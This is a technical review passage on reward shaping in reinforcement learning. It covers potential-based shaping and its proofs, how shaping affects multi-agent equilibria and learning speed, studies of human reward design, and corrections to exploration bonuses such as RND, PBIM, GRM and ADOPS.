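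$$-R^{\text{adv}}(s,a) + \gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a).$$

Once learning settles, this quantity averages 0, so the shaping reward $\gamma\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a)$ averages the advice reward $R^{\text{adv}}(s,a)$. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that if the potentials all start at 0, nothing needs to be added back to the shaped values, and the agent can take the action with the highest one.

This claim conflicts with what is known about arbitrary rewards. An agent whose shaping reward has become $R^{\text{adv}}$ is in effect learning from $R + R^{\text{adv}}$. If the advice were the original corridor hints, the agent would have the same reason to loop as before.

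In *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (2021), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof. The original proof added back the initial potential $\Phi_0(s,a)$, but the correct amount at time $t$ is the current potential $\Phi_t(s,a)$. The two are the same only for the agent's first decision, because after that the potentials are no longer 0 and differ between actions.

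Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested their method only with helpful advice, in a 20-by-20 grid and on balancing a pole on a cart. Behboudian and colleagues obtained similar results on both tasks. The agents learned faster with the advice, so these tests did not reveal the error.

Behboudian and colleagues then tried bad advice in a four-cell grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an advice reward of 1 for every move away from it. The agent using the original method never settled on the shortest route, even with more random exploration, because a detour earned more combined reward. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.3, an agent next to the goal gets 1 by entering immediately, but $1 + 0.3^2 = 1.09$ by moving away, coming back and then entering. An agent that added back the current potential did learn the shortest route.

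However, when given good advice, which favoured moves toward the goal in the same small grid, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. The method learns from the negative of the advice, so a recommended action gets a negative potential that keeps falling early in training. The agent adds back the latest potential, which is lower than the ones that shaped its earlier rewards, so the recommended action looks worse than it should. The problem faded after about 50 episodes, when the potentials had nearly stopped changing.

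Behboudian and colleagues' alternative does not change the task reward. The agent learns one set of values from the task reward and another from the advice, combines them when choosing an action, and gradually reduces the weight of the advice to 0. In their tests, agents learned faster with good advice and recovered from bad advice once its weight reached 0. The designer has to decide how quickly to reduce the weight, which is easier if they already know how good the advice is.

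### Several agents learning together

When several agents learn in the same environment, the best policy for one depends on what the others do, so theorists look for Nash equilibria, combinations of policies where no agent can do better by changing only its own. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2011 that potential-based shaping neither adds nor removes equilibria. Lu and colleagues proved this independently and allowed each agent to have its own potentials. A 2012 result extends the guarantee to potentials that change.

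But a game can have several equilibria, some much better than others, and shaping can affect which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko showed this with a two-agent coordination game. The first agent chooses between a safe branch that pays 5 and a risky branch. On the risky branch, each agent then picks one of two actions. They get 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. Taking the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. Failing to match is not, because the first agent could switch to the safe branch.

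While both agents are choosing at random, the risky branch gives an average reward of 0, so the safe branch seems better. Without shaping, agents learned to coordinate to get the reward of 10 less than 10% of the time. Devlin and Kudenko then gave agents random potentials that changed on every visit and were often larger than the task rewards, and these agents coordinated more often. Even when the state for a failed match had a potential between 35 and 50 and every other state's potential was at most 15, the agents never settled on it.

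The shaping helped here because it changed what the agents explored, and each agent's exploration affected what the other learned. The potentials contained no useful information, so the improvement was luck. In another game, a similar change in exploration could lead agents away from a good equilibrium. Potential-based shaping leaves the set of equilibria unchanged, but a designer still has to test which one the agents reach.

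The rule about endings also matters in this game. Grześ considered a version that stops after two moves. If the state reached by a failed match keeps a large potential at the end, failing to match becomes an equilibrium. Without discounting, any potential above 20 is large enough, because the agents then get more than 10 for failing to match. In Devlin and Kudenko's version, play continued from that state, so the agents lost the added reward when they left it.

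### When training stops too soon

If a designer has met all these conditions and a single agent is learning alone, shaping doesn't change which policy is best. But the agent still has to find that policy, and a poor potential can keep it from doing so throughout training.

Suppose the potential in a maze is minus the straight-line distance to the goal. The agent is in a dead end 3 steps from the goal in a straight line, with a wall in between. The route round the wall takes 23 steps, and the first ten lead to a point 13 steps from the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10, and $\gamma = 0.99$. Staying in the dead end returns 3 in shaped reward, while going round returns about 11, so going round is the best policy. But after the first ten steps of the detour, the agent has lost about 8.8. If it has never reached the goal, it has no evidence that the loss is worthwhile, while standing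 still gives it a steady 0.03 a step. It may need a long run of lucky exploratory moves to get out, like the agent that stayed in its starting cell in the long corridor.

If training stops after a fixed number of steps, a potential that slows learning may leave the agent with a worse policy. Müller and Kudenko write that inaccurate answers from their image model can only reduce the gain in learning speed and don't risk making the learned policy worse. That is true if the agent trains for long enough with an algorithm that finds the optimal policy. Devlin and Kudenko's maze agents recovered from random potentials, but they had 1,000 episodes in a maze small enough to store the values in a table.

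Müller and Kudenko also limit their potentials to 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent then receives at least 0.1 on the step that reaches the goal. This limit is meant to help an agent that is still learning, and policy invariance doesn't require it.

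## Why do designers still use shaping that carries no guarantee?

Most designers write auxiliary rewards that could change the best policy. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) report in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping, even though it guarantees that the best policy stays the same. This is partly because a useful potential is hard to write, and a learner can fail to benefit even from a good one. Some also defend shaping without the guarantee on principle, arguing that an agent with limited planning, memory or time may earn more task reward if it trains on a different reward. Critics reply that a reward tuned to one learner may fail with another.

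### Every state needs a value

To write an ordinary hint, a designer only has to decide that one thing is good, such as a robot keeping its torso upright. A potential must score every state on a single scale, and it guides the agent well only if those scores roughly follow the return available from each state. If a robot falling over near the finish scores higher than one running well near the start, the potential will encourage falls until the agent learns better. Designers can have a program learn the potential, as Müller and Kudenko did with a vision language model, but then they have a second model to train and check.

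Another reason is habit. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error. A designer who tests each reward on the agent at hand may see little use for a theorem about all possible environments.

### A running robot

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues, 2023) compared the two kinds of shaping on a simulated humanoid robot with ten leg joints. The task reward was for running and turning at commanded speeds, with penalties such as those for effort and falling. The researchers added three shaping rewards, for keeping the torso upright, keeping the body about 0.6 metres high, and holding the legs straight and symmetrical. In the ordinary version, the robot earned these rewards at every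 step it held a good posture. The potential-based version used the same three formulas as potentials, so writing them took no extra work. In this version, the robot earned reward only when its posture improved and lost reward when it got worse.

Over ten runs of each version, potential-based shaping led to only marginally faster learning and a marginally higher task return. Its returns were more consistent, with a variance of 0.95, compared with 1.91 for ordinary shaping and 2.03 for no shaping. Agents without shaping ran with their legs turned inward and often fell on fast turns, problems that both kinds of shaping fixed.

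Jeon and colleagues found a larger difference when they varied the weight of each hint from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. Potential-based shaping gave similar results across the range. When ordinary hints were weighted heavily, the robot held the rewarded posture and did worse at the task. The reward for an upright torso was especially harmful, because a running body naturally leans and sways. For a designer who would otherwise spend days adjusting weights, consistent results may matter more than a small gain in speed.

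However, the potential-based version didn't strictly have the guarantee. Training became unstable when Jeon and colleagues included the discount factor in the shaping formula, so they left it out there but kept $\gamma = 0.99$ for the agent. As in the corridor, this omission adds $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s')$ to the correct reward at every step, which here is 1% of the ordinary hint. Even at ten times the tuned weight, it equals an ordinary hint with a weight of 0.1, and the smallest weights they tried for the ordinary hints were between 0.1 and 0.5. The potential-based runs therefore never had a larger steady reward for posture than the ordinary runs, which probably helped make the potential-based runs so robust.

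### A constant that should not matter

The correct formula can penalise progress. If the potential rises by $\delta$ in one step, the agent earns $\gamma(\Phi(s)+\delta) - \Phi(s)$, which is negative whenever

$$\delta < \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\Phi(s).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential near 1, any improvement smaller than about 0.01 produces a negative reward. The humanoid acted 100 times a second, so its posture could change only a little at each step.

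These penalties cancel over a whole run, but a learner reacts to them long before then. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this matters. Suppose a Q-learning agent starts with the same estimate $Q_0$ for every action. After it tries an action for the first time, it moves that estimate toward the shaped reward plus $\gamma Q_0$. The estimate therefore rises only if

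$$R + F > (1-\gamma)Q_0.$$

Suppose every move in the five-cell corridor gives a reward of $-1$, the potentials are the cell numbers, and all estimates start at 0. With shaping, the first step forward earns $-1 + 0.99 = -0.01$. Although the agent has moved the right way, its estimate for that action falls below 0, the estimate for actions it hasn't tried, so it will try those first.

Subtracting 100 from the potential of every cell except the goal, which stays at 0, adds 1 to the reward for each step that doesn't enter the goal. The first step forward then earns 0.99, and a step back from cell 1 earns −1, so the agent repeats forward steps as soon as it finds them. Every policy's return from the starting cell rises by exactly 100, so the best policy stays the same, but the constant changes what the agent does while its estimates are still wrong.

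Müller and Kudenko tested this in a grid where the potential was a perfect guide to the goal. When only the goal gave a reward, agents found the best route within 250,000 steps only if the constant matched their starting estimates. When each move gave a reward of -1, agents with the matching constant either learned very quickly or failed completely. A large negative constant makes ending an episode seem rewarding, even by running out of time. Some agents kept returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out.

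For a small problem, the designer can change the starting estimates instead, since Wiewiora showed that the two are equivalent. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network produces the estimates, so the designer can't easily set them. Müller and Kudenko therefore also tried different constants with deep Q-networks. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill and loses 1 per step, only two of the constants produced agents that reliably solved the task, and the better one offset the step penalty. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it balances a pole, constants that raised the reward for ordinary steps also made dropping the pole look rewarding, and agents trained with them dropped it almost at once.

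Potential-based shaping can fail even with an ideal potential. On a 25-by-25 grid, Müller and Kudenko used the true optimal values as potentials. Agents whose value estimates started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at 1 or −1 hadn't learned the route after 100,000 steps. A designer who chooses potential-based shaping doesn't have to balance the shaping reward against the task reward, but may have to tune a constant instead.

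### The case for a different reward

Designers could accept all this tuning as the price of keeping the best policy unchanged. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, and Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, developed an argument that they shouldn't always insist on this. It has four premises:

1. The designer cares how much task reward the agent actually earns during its lifetime.
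2. Real agents have limited foresight, memory and time, so an agent that trains on the task reward may fall well short of the best policy.
3. A limited agent's behaviour depends on its reward as well as its learning algorithm, and the designer can choose both.
4. For some limited agents, another reward leads to more task reward than the task reward itself does.

The designer should therefore choose whichever reward makes this particular agent do best at the task, even if an unlimited agent would behave differently under that reward. The first three premises are hard to dispute, but the fourth needs evidence. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that it is false for unlimited agents, which have nothing to gain from a substitute reward.

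Singh and colleagues looked for evidence in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent scored a point for each step on which it wasn't hungry, but it couldn't eat while thirsty, and it became thirsty again at random. They tried 3,240 rewards, each giving a fixed amount for each combination of hunger and thirst. Many did better than any reward that ignored thirst. The best gave a hungry agent 0.04 less per step when it was also thirsty, and only a narrow range of penalties worked well. With some other rewards, the agent avoided thirst far more of the time but ate less, because it was collecting the reward for drinking.

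This experiment supports the fourth premise for a learner with limited time. But it doesn't show that the better reward must have a different best policy, so it isn't yet an argument against policy invariance.

Sorg and colleagues gave a stronger example. Their agent searched for worms at the ends of three short corridors. Whenever it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The agent couldn't see a worm until it reached it and couldn't remember which corridors it had already checked. It could plan as far ahead as necessary, but the model it planned with treated what it currently saw as the whole state of the world.

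The researchers added a reward of $1 - 1/c$ for each action, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in the same place. This encourages the agent to take actions it hasn't recently taken there. They then searched for the best weights for the added reward and the task reward, and the added reward's weight came out almost seven times as large.

| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
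|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | 1,200 |
| Task reward plus reward for neglected actions | 0.0745 | 14,900 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 0.1153 | 23,060 |

The agent trained on the task reward did far worse than chance, probably because it kept going back to where it had last eaten. With the added reward, it kept touring the corridors and ate about 65% as many worms as an agent without its limits. The added reward never fades, so the agent could have kept collecting it indefinitely. This did no harm because visiting neglected places was also a good way to find worms.

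Potential-based shaping couldn't have fixed this agent if the potential depended only on what the agent could see. Such shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in any Markov decision process, including the agent's mistaken model of the corridors, and the agent was already following the optimal policy for that model.

In another of their experiments, the agent could see the worm but planned only a few steps ahead. The added reward again helped, except when the agent couldn't plan at all or could plan the eight steps it needed. Using the true optimal values as potentials could also have worked, since the agent would then need to look only one step ahead. If short foresight is the only problem, the designer can therefore address it with good values and keep the guarantee.

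Finding these rewards took a computer search that simulated agents with many candidate weights and scored them on the task. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues use the term "weak mitigation" for existing results of this kind, which show that better rewards exist. A designer also has to consider the computation needed to find them.

### How much faster can learning be?

According to Laud and DeJong's result on the reward horizon, a shaping reward that brings accurate feedback sooner can save an exponential amount of training. This saving depends on the feedback being accurate, and a designer can't be sure that it is.

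Gupta and colleagues measured the benefit of shaping by the number of states the agent no longer has to explore. The designer supplies a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of each state's optimal value and a factor $\beta$ large enough that the true value never exceeds $\beta\tilde V(s)$. The agent caps its own estimate at $\beta\tilde V(s)$. Suppose the best route from a junction is worth 10 and the designer's estimate for one corridor is 4. If $\beta = 1.5$, the corridor can be worth at most 6, so the agent soon stops entering it and never explores what lies beyond. Raising $\beta$ to 3 lifts the cap to 12, and the agent then has to explore the corridor.

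Gupta and colleagues proved a limit on regret, the total task reward an agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the part that grows fastest with the number of episodes $T$ is

$$H\beta\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{|S_{\text{remain}}|\,|A|\,T},$$

where $H$ is the length of an episode, $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the highest estimate, $|A|$ is the number of actions and $|S_{\text{remain}}|$ is the number of states the estimates don't rule out. Because of the square root, ruling out half the states lowers this term by only 29%, while ruling out 99% lowers it by 90%. In simulated mazes, their method helped most when one corridor led away from the goal and the agent could ignore it. It helped less in a maze with a single corridor.

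This result doesn't directly cover the kind of auxiliary reward designers usually write. The estimates set the ceiling and the size of an exploration bonus that shrinks as the agent gains experience, so it leaves no permanent reward for the agent to exploit. The simulations also used estimates made by distorting the true optimal values, which a designer wouldn't have.

A designer can also use value estimates to shorten how far ahead the agent has to look. Gupta and colleagues describe Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan's *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as a method of this kind. Inaccurate estimates can bias the agent's choices. Suppose the left of two doors leads to a return of 10 and the right to 8, but the designer's estimates are 7 and 8. An agent that looks one step ahead and relies on the estimates for the rest will choose the right door however long it trains. An agent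 that learns the full consequences will choose the left, but it needs more experience. Jeon and colleagues describe a robotics method by Westenbroek and colleagues that faces this trade-off. It could use a discount factor of zero when its value estimates were good, but needed a higher one when they were too inaccurate.

### Rewards tuned to one learner

If the best reward depends on the agent's limits, it may stop being the best when the agent changes. Booth and colleagues tested this in a version of Singh and colleagues' food-and-water task with 200-step episodes. They trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 rewards at three discount factors and ranked the rewards by how often the agents were fed. The rankings at different discount factors were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means identical order. Each score was an average of only ten runs, so chance must have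 reordered many rewards of similar quality, but some differences were far too large to be chance. In 1,000 further runs, agents trained on one reward were fed for about 13,000 steps in total at a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,000 at 0.8.

Changing the learning algorithm had a similar effect. The same reward led to about 232,000 fed steps with one deep learning method and 107 with another.

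Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour to train the best agent they could. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. They chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task reward alone, but 97% of participants shaped it.

Of the rewards participants submitted, 53% failed to specify the task, meaning that in at least one placement of the food and water, the policy that earned the most reward was worse at staying fed than another policy. Most of these errors appeared only when food and water were far apart. One participant gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it had only one of these needs and 1 when it had neither. With food and water in opposite corners, the best policy for this reward was to stay at the water and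 collect 0.5 per step. The walk to the food could take nine steps, with a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each, so the agent would arrive thirsty and unable to eat about 61% of the time.

Participants' comments suggest why they made such mistakes. When choosing reward values, 83% ranked the states from best to worst, while only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. Like the trainers Knox and Stone studied, they treated a reward as a judgement of the present moment.

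Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants, 15 of the 22 they could assess, overfitted their reward to their own algorithm and settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if a reward that person had tried and rejected produced at least four more fed steps per episode than the one they chose, with at least one of three standard algorithms. Participants had only been asked to do well with the algorithm they chose, so this figure is better evidence of how poorly rewards transfer than of how well people did the job.

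Tuned rewards do sometimes transfer. Sorg and colleagues took reward weights tuned for an agent in one small world and used them for the same agent in another, where its model failed for a different reason. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step, nearly as many as with weights tuned for the second world (0.081) and more than twice as many as with the task reward alone (0.034). However, this test kept the same agent, whereas Booth and colleagues changed the learner.

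Singh, Sorg and their colleagues have established that a limited agent can do much better with a reward other than the task reward. The worm experiment shows this in a case where a potential over the agent's observations can't help. They found their rewards by search, so they haven't shown that a person could write one by hand. Booth and colleagues have shown that experienced people often get such a reward wrong, even in a small grid, though they studied only one task. Their participants could only attach a fixed reward to each state, so the study doesn't show whether potential-based shaping would have prevented the errors. Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. A designer who does this can retune the second reward for each new learner and still judge every learner by the first.

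## Are exploration bonuses farmed in the same way?

Exploration bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching states that are new or hard to predict, mostly shrink as the agent learns, so it usually can't farm them forever the way it can farm a fixed auxiliary reward. To do that, it needs a source of novelty that never runs out, such as a television showing random pictures. Some corrections to these bonuses provably keep the best policy unchanged, but in the hardest game tested, the earlier corrections left agents worse at the task than the uncorrected bonus did.

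### Bonuses that shrink

A program calculates an exploration bonus from the agent's own experience. Researchers call this kind of reward intrinsic motivation, and Bahrpeyma treats it as shaping that changes during training. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes bonuses based on counts from bonuses based on prediction errors. A simple count-based bonus is

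$$F = \frac{\alpha}{n(s)},$$

where $n(s)$ is the number of times the agent has visited state $s$, including the current visit, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. The second visit earns half as much as the first.

For a prediction-error bonus, the program trains a model to predict what the agent will observe next and rewards the agent for the model's mistakes:

$$F = \lVert f(x_t,a_t) - g(x_{t+1})\rVert^2.$$

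Here $x_t$ is the agent's observation at step $t$, $g$ condenses the next observation into a list of features, and $f$ is the model's prediction of those features. As the model gets more data from a place, its predictions improve and the bonus there falls.

With a fixed bonus of 1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting forever beside a goal worth 10 was worth 100 to the agent. With a count-based bonus of $1/n$, waiting forever is worth only about 4.7, so the agent does better to finish. However, it does better still if it waits briefly first. Each step of delay reduces the goal's discounted value by 0.1, and the bonus stays above 0.1 for nine steps, so the agent's best plan is to wait nine steps and then enter.

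If the program counts visits over the agent's lifetime, waiting is no longer worthwhile in the next episode, and the agent enters at once. If the program restarts the count in each episode, the agent waits nine steps every time, however long it trains.

### The noisy television

A prediction-error bonus doesn't fade when the outcome is random, because the model can't learn to predict it. Suppose a television shows the result of a new coin toss at each step, scored 0 or 1. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. At $\gamma = 0.99$, watching forever earns a discounted total of 25, more than a goal worth 10.

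*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces this problem to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991, when he proposed prediction errors as a reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested it by putting a television in a simulated nine-room maze. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a prediction-error bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

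The researchers then added a television and an action that changed its channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently after long training. One of the two bonuses they tried used features chosen to reveal which action the agent had just taken, so it should have ignored a television that changed by itself. Letting the agent change the channel made the test harder for this bonus because the noise then depended on the agent's actions.

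This experiment shows that noise can slow an agent down for a long time, but not that the agent will settle on watching television. Burda and colleagues built the maze because they hadn't seen the problem in their experiments on games. However, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that Whidden encountered a version of it in 2023 when he trained an agent to play Pokémon, in which the images of bushes are naturally noisy.

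Burda and colleagues point out that predictions can stay just as bad without true randomness if the learning algorithm is poor, the model is too simple or information is missing.

Agents with count-based bonuses have reliably avoided noisy televisions in small grid worlds. But counting is impractical when an environment has a huge number of states. It also doesn't help if the random picture is part of the state, because then almost every state is new.

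Another remedy, which Schmidhuber also proposed in 1991, is to reward the improvement in the model's predictions instead of their errors. For the coin toss, the error stays at 0.25, so there is no improvement to reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) introduces a method based on the same idea but still describes exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

### Courting danger in Montezuma's Revenge

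In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys and treasure in a temple full of traps and goes long stretches without scoring. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) reports that an agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million.

The paper's bonus, known as RND, uses two neural networks. The first has random weights that never change. The second learns to reproduce the first one's output for each observation, and the agent's bonus is the second network's error. The first network always gives the same output for the same observation, so the second can learn to predict it.

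In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and got on and off disappearing bridges. The paper calls this "dancing with skulls" and reports similar behaviour in Pitfall!, another game. A likely reason is that agents rarely survive long in such places, so the second network has few examples to learn from. The observation is qualitative, so we can't tell from it how many points the agent lost by dancing.

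RND can also reward agents for watching noise, since pictures that never repeat are always new inputs. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), agents carried a television through a 3D maze and could watch it at any time, and watching it produced the highest RND bonuses.

### Do the bonuses help with the task?

*Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared several recent bonuses on Atari games, all with the Rainbow learning algorithm. Bonuses did not significantly improve scores in Montezuma's Revenge or in a set of seven games known to be hard to explore. In games where exploration isn't a problem, they sometimes lowered scores and could do worse than taking an occasional random action.

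Farming could explain the lower scores, but a changing bonus can also lower them by disrupting learning. The lack of improvement is harder to explain, because agents in the maze needed the bonus to find the goal at all. One possible explanation is that earlier researchers credited bonuses with gains that came from better learning algorithms. Ali Taïga and colleagues tested only one algorithm, so a bonus might still help a different learner.

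A designer can also let the bonus count for less when the agent doesn't need it. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, do this with a method called EIPO, which trains two policies. One, $\pi_{E+I}$, learns from the task reward and the bonus, and the other, $\pi_E$, learns from the task reward alone. The method alternates between collecting experience with each policy, and compares them through the quantity

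$$J^{\alpha}_{E+I}(\pi_{E+I}) - \alpha J_E(\pi_E).$$

The first term is the return of $\pi_{E+I}$ in both rewards, with more weight on the task reward when $\alpha$ is larger. The second is $\alpha$ times the task return of $\pi_E$. So $\alpha$ sets the penalty for doing worse at the task than a policy that ignores the bonus, and EIPO adjusts it during training. But EIPO needs extra networks and computation, and it doesn't guarantee that the best policy stays the same.

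### Paying the bonus back

Forbes and colleagues make ordinary exploration bonuses cancel over an episode, as potential-based rewards do. Their first method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses as usual and takes them all back on the last step. In an episode of $N$ steps, numbered from 0, the last reward is

$$F'_{N-1} = -\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\frac{F_n}{\gamma^{\,N-1-n}}.$$

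The division by $\gamma$ adds interest. A later repayment has to be larger to cancel an earlier bonus after discounting.

Their more general method, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), lets the designer choose when the agent repays each bonus:

$$F'_t = F_t - \sum_{i=0}^{t} m_{t,i}\,\frac{F_i}{\gamma^{\,t-i}}.$$

Here $m_{t,i}$ is the share of step $i$'s bonus that is subtracted from the agent's reward at step $t$. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1, and no bonus can be subtracted before the agent receives it. In the experiments, each bonus was subtracted after a fixed delay, or on the last step if that came sooner.

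Suppose an agent enters two new squares and then returns to one of them, for count-based bonuses of 1, 1 and 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the corrected rewards are:

| Step | Plain bonus | PBIM | GRM with a delay of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.11 |
| 2 (last) | 0.5 | −2.35 | −1.11 |
| Discounted total | 2.3 | 0 | 0 |

Under PBIM, the last reward is $-(1/0.81 + 1/0.9)$. Both methods omit the bonus of 0.5 because there is no later step in which to subtract it.

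At any point in the episode, the agent will later lose a fixed amount for past bonuses and the full value of every future one. Its next action therefore can't change its net bonus, and the best policy stays the same. The proof requires that episodes end and that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Count-based bonuses and RND meet the second condition. Rewards for "empowerment" generally don't, because they depend on what the agent could do from a state in the future.

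Forbes and colleagues tested the corrections in an 8-by-8 grid where an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus was $\alpha/n$, where $n$ is the visit count, reset every episode. With $\alpha = 0.025$ and $\gamma = 0.995$, delaying one step beside the goal reduces its discounted reward by 0.005, but a second step on the same square earns a bonus of 0.0125, so the agent gains by delaying. The table shows what agents learned at this setting. In the rows marked "average subtracted", the program first subtracted the average bonus from each bonus.

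| Auxiliary reward | Training steps to converge | Steps per episode afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 635 |
| Plain bonus | 6.1 million | 62 |
| PBIM | never | 635 |
| PBIM, average subtracted | 1.3 million | 51 |
| GRM, delay of 1 | 5.9 million | 36 |
| GRM, delay of 1, average subtracted | 1.7 million | 38 |
| GRM, delay of 10 | 1.2 million | 38 |
| GRM, delay of 10, average subtracted | 1.2 million | 38 |

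Agents with the plain bonus reached the goal but took over 20 more steps than most agents trained with GRM, which is a mild form of farming. Each row appears to come from a single training run with 16 parallel copies of the game, so small differences mean little.

Subtracting the average mattered a great deal for PBIM. Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, so without the subtraction, the agent faces a large penalty at the end of every episode. It can learn that places near the end, including the goal, are bad. The agent trained without the subtraction didn't find the best policy in 10 million steps.

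Forbes and colleagues also used RND in a grid beside a cliff, where the shortest route took 13 steps and an ordinary Q-learning agent found it in about 500 episodes. With the plain bonus, agents took about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards and settled on a slower route. With a repayment delay of 1, they consistently learned the shortest route. Nothing in this grid was random, although the researchers call the failure a textbook noisy television. They made the RND network learn very slowly because a higher learning rate might have reduced the bonus to almost zero, leaving nothing to farm. The result therefore shows how corrections work when a bonus persists, but provides little evidence of how often bonuses do persist.

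### When the repayment explodes

Because later rewards are discounted, the deduction that cancels a bonus must be larger the later it comes, and it can become enormous. In Montezuma's Revenge, an episode can last 4,500 steps, and the researchers used a discount factor of 0.99 for the bonus. Cancelling a bonus of 1 from the first step then requires a deduction of more than $10^{19}$ on the last. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, a later paper from the same group, reports that agents with PBIM learned to stand still and never scored a point.

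The paper's own method, ADOPS, asks for no repayment. It changes a bonus only when the bonus would reverse the agent's preference between actions. The agent keeps separate estimates for the two rewards. $V_E$ and $V_I$ are the task return and the bonus return it expects from its current state $s$, $V_I(s')$ is the bonus return it expects from the next state, and $Q_E$ is the task return it expects from the action it has taken. The program adds a correction $F_2$ to the bonus $F$:

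$$F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\;D-\epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E,\\ \max(0,\;D) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E,\end{cases}$$

$$\text{where}\quad D = V_E - Q_E + V_I - \gamma V_I(s') - F$$

and $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number.

Suppose the agent expects a task return of 8 and a bonus return of 1, for a total of 9. A detour has a task return of only 7 but earns a bonus of 3, with no bonuses afterwards, for a total of 10. Because this exceeds 9, the program cuts the bonus to just under 2, which brings the total to just under 9. If the detour's bonus had been 1.5, its total would have been 8.5 and the program would have left the bonus unchanged. The agent's total bonus can therefore depend on what it does, which potential-based shaping rules out.

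Now suppose another action is worth 8.5 for the task and earns no bonus. The program adds 0.5, so the total of 9 only ties with the agent's current behaviour, and the agent has no strict reason to switch. The proof handles this by assuming that training settles only on "stable" policies. Once the agent adopts the better action, going back looks worse, so a learner that keeps trying both should end up with the better one. The proof also starts from exact values, and extending it to a neural network's estimates requires assuming that those estimates converge. But ADOPS doesn't need episodes to end, and it allows bonuses to depend on later actions.

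The researchers compared the methods in Montezuma's Revenge, with 20 training runs for most of them. GRM worked best with a delay of 1, but still scored significantly below plain RND. They also adapted Behboudian and colleagues' approach, reducing the bonus's weight to zero by halfway through training. Those agents did well at first, then lost much of their score as the weight neared zero and never recovered.

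All three versions of ADOPS beat these earlier corrections. The best one phased the correction in gradually, because the agent's value estimates are poor early in training. It was the only version the paper reports as significantly better than plain RND ($p = 0.038$), which is modest evidence because the paper tested several versions in one game. The comparison also left out EIPO.

### Rewarding what the agent knows

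PBIM and GRM cancel the whole bonus by the end of each episode, but what the agent has learned is still useful in the next one. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, make this criticism and propose a potential that covers the agent's knowledge as well as its position. They represent this knowledge by the history $h_t$, everything the agent has observed and done up to step $t$ of its training. The auxiliary reward is

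$$F(h_t) = \gamma\Phi(h_t) - \Phi(h_{t-1}).$$

For example, $\Phi$ could be the number of different squares the agent has ever visited.

They proved two results. The first is that rewards of this form, and no other, are guaranteed to leave the best learning algorithm unchanged. Designers judge a learning algorithm by the reward an agent earns while it is still learning.

The second result is about ordinary training, where the designer wants a good final policy. It requires a potential that never falls and has an upper limit. Then, for any margin $\epsilon$, there is a point in training after which the best policy for the shaped reward earns within $\epsilon$ of the highest possible task return. This is because a potential that only rises toward a limit must eventually stop rising noticeably, and the agent then gains almost nothing by pursuing it. The theorem gives no bound on how long this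 takes.

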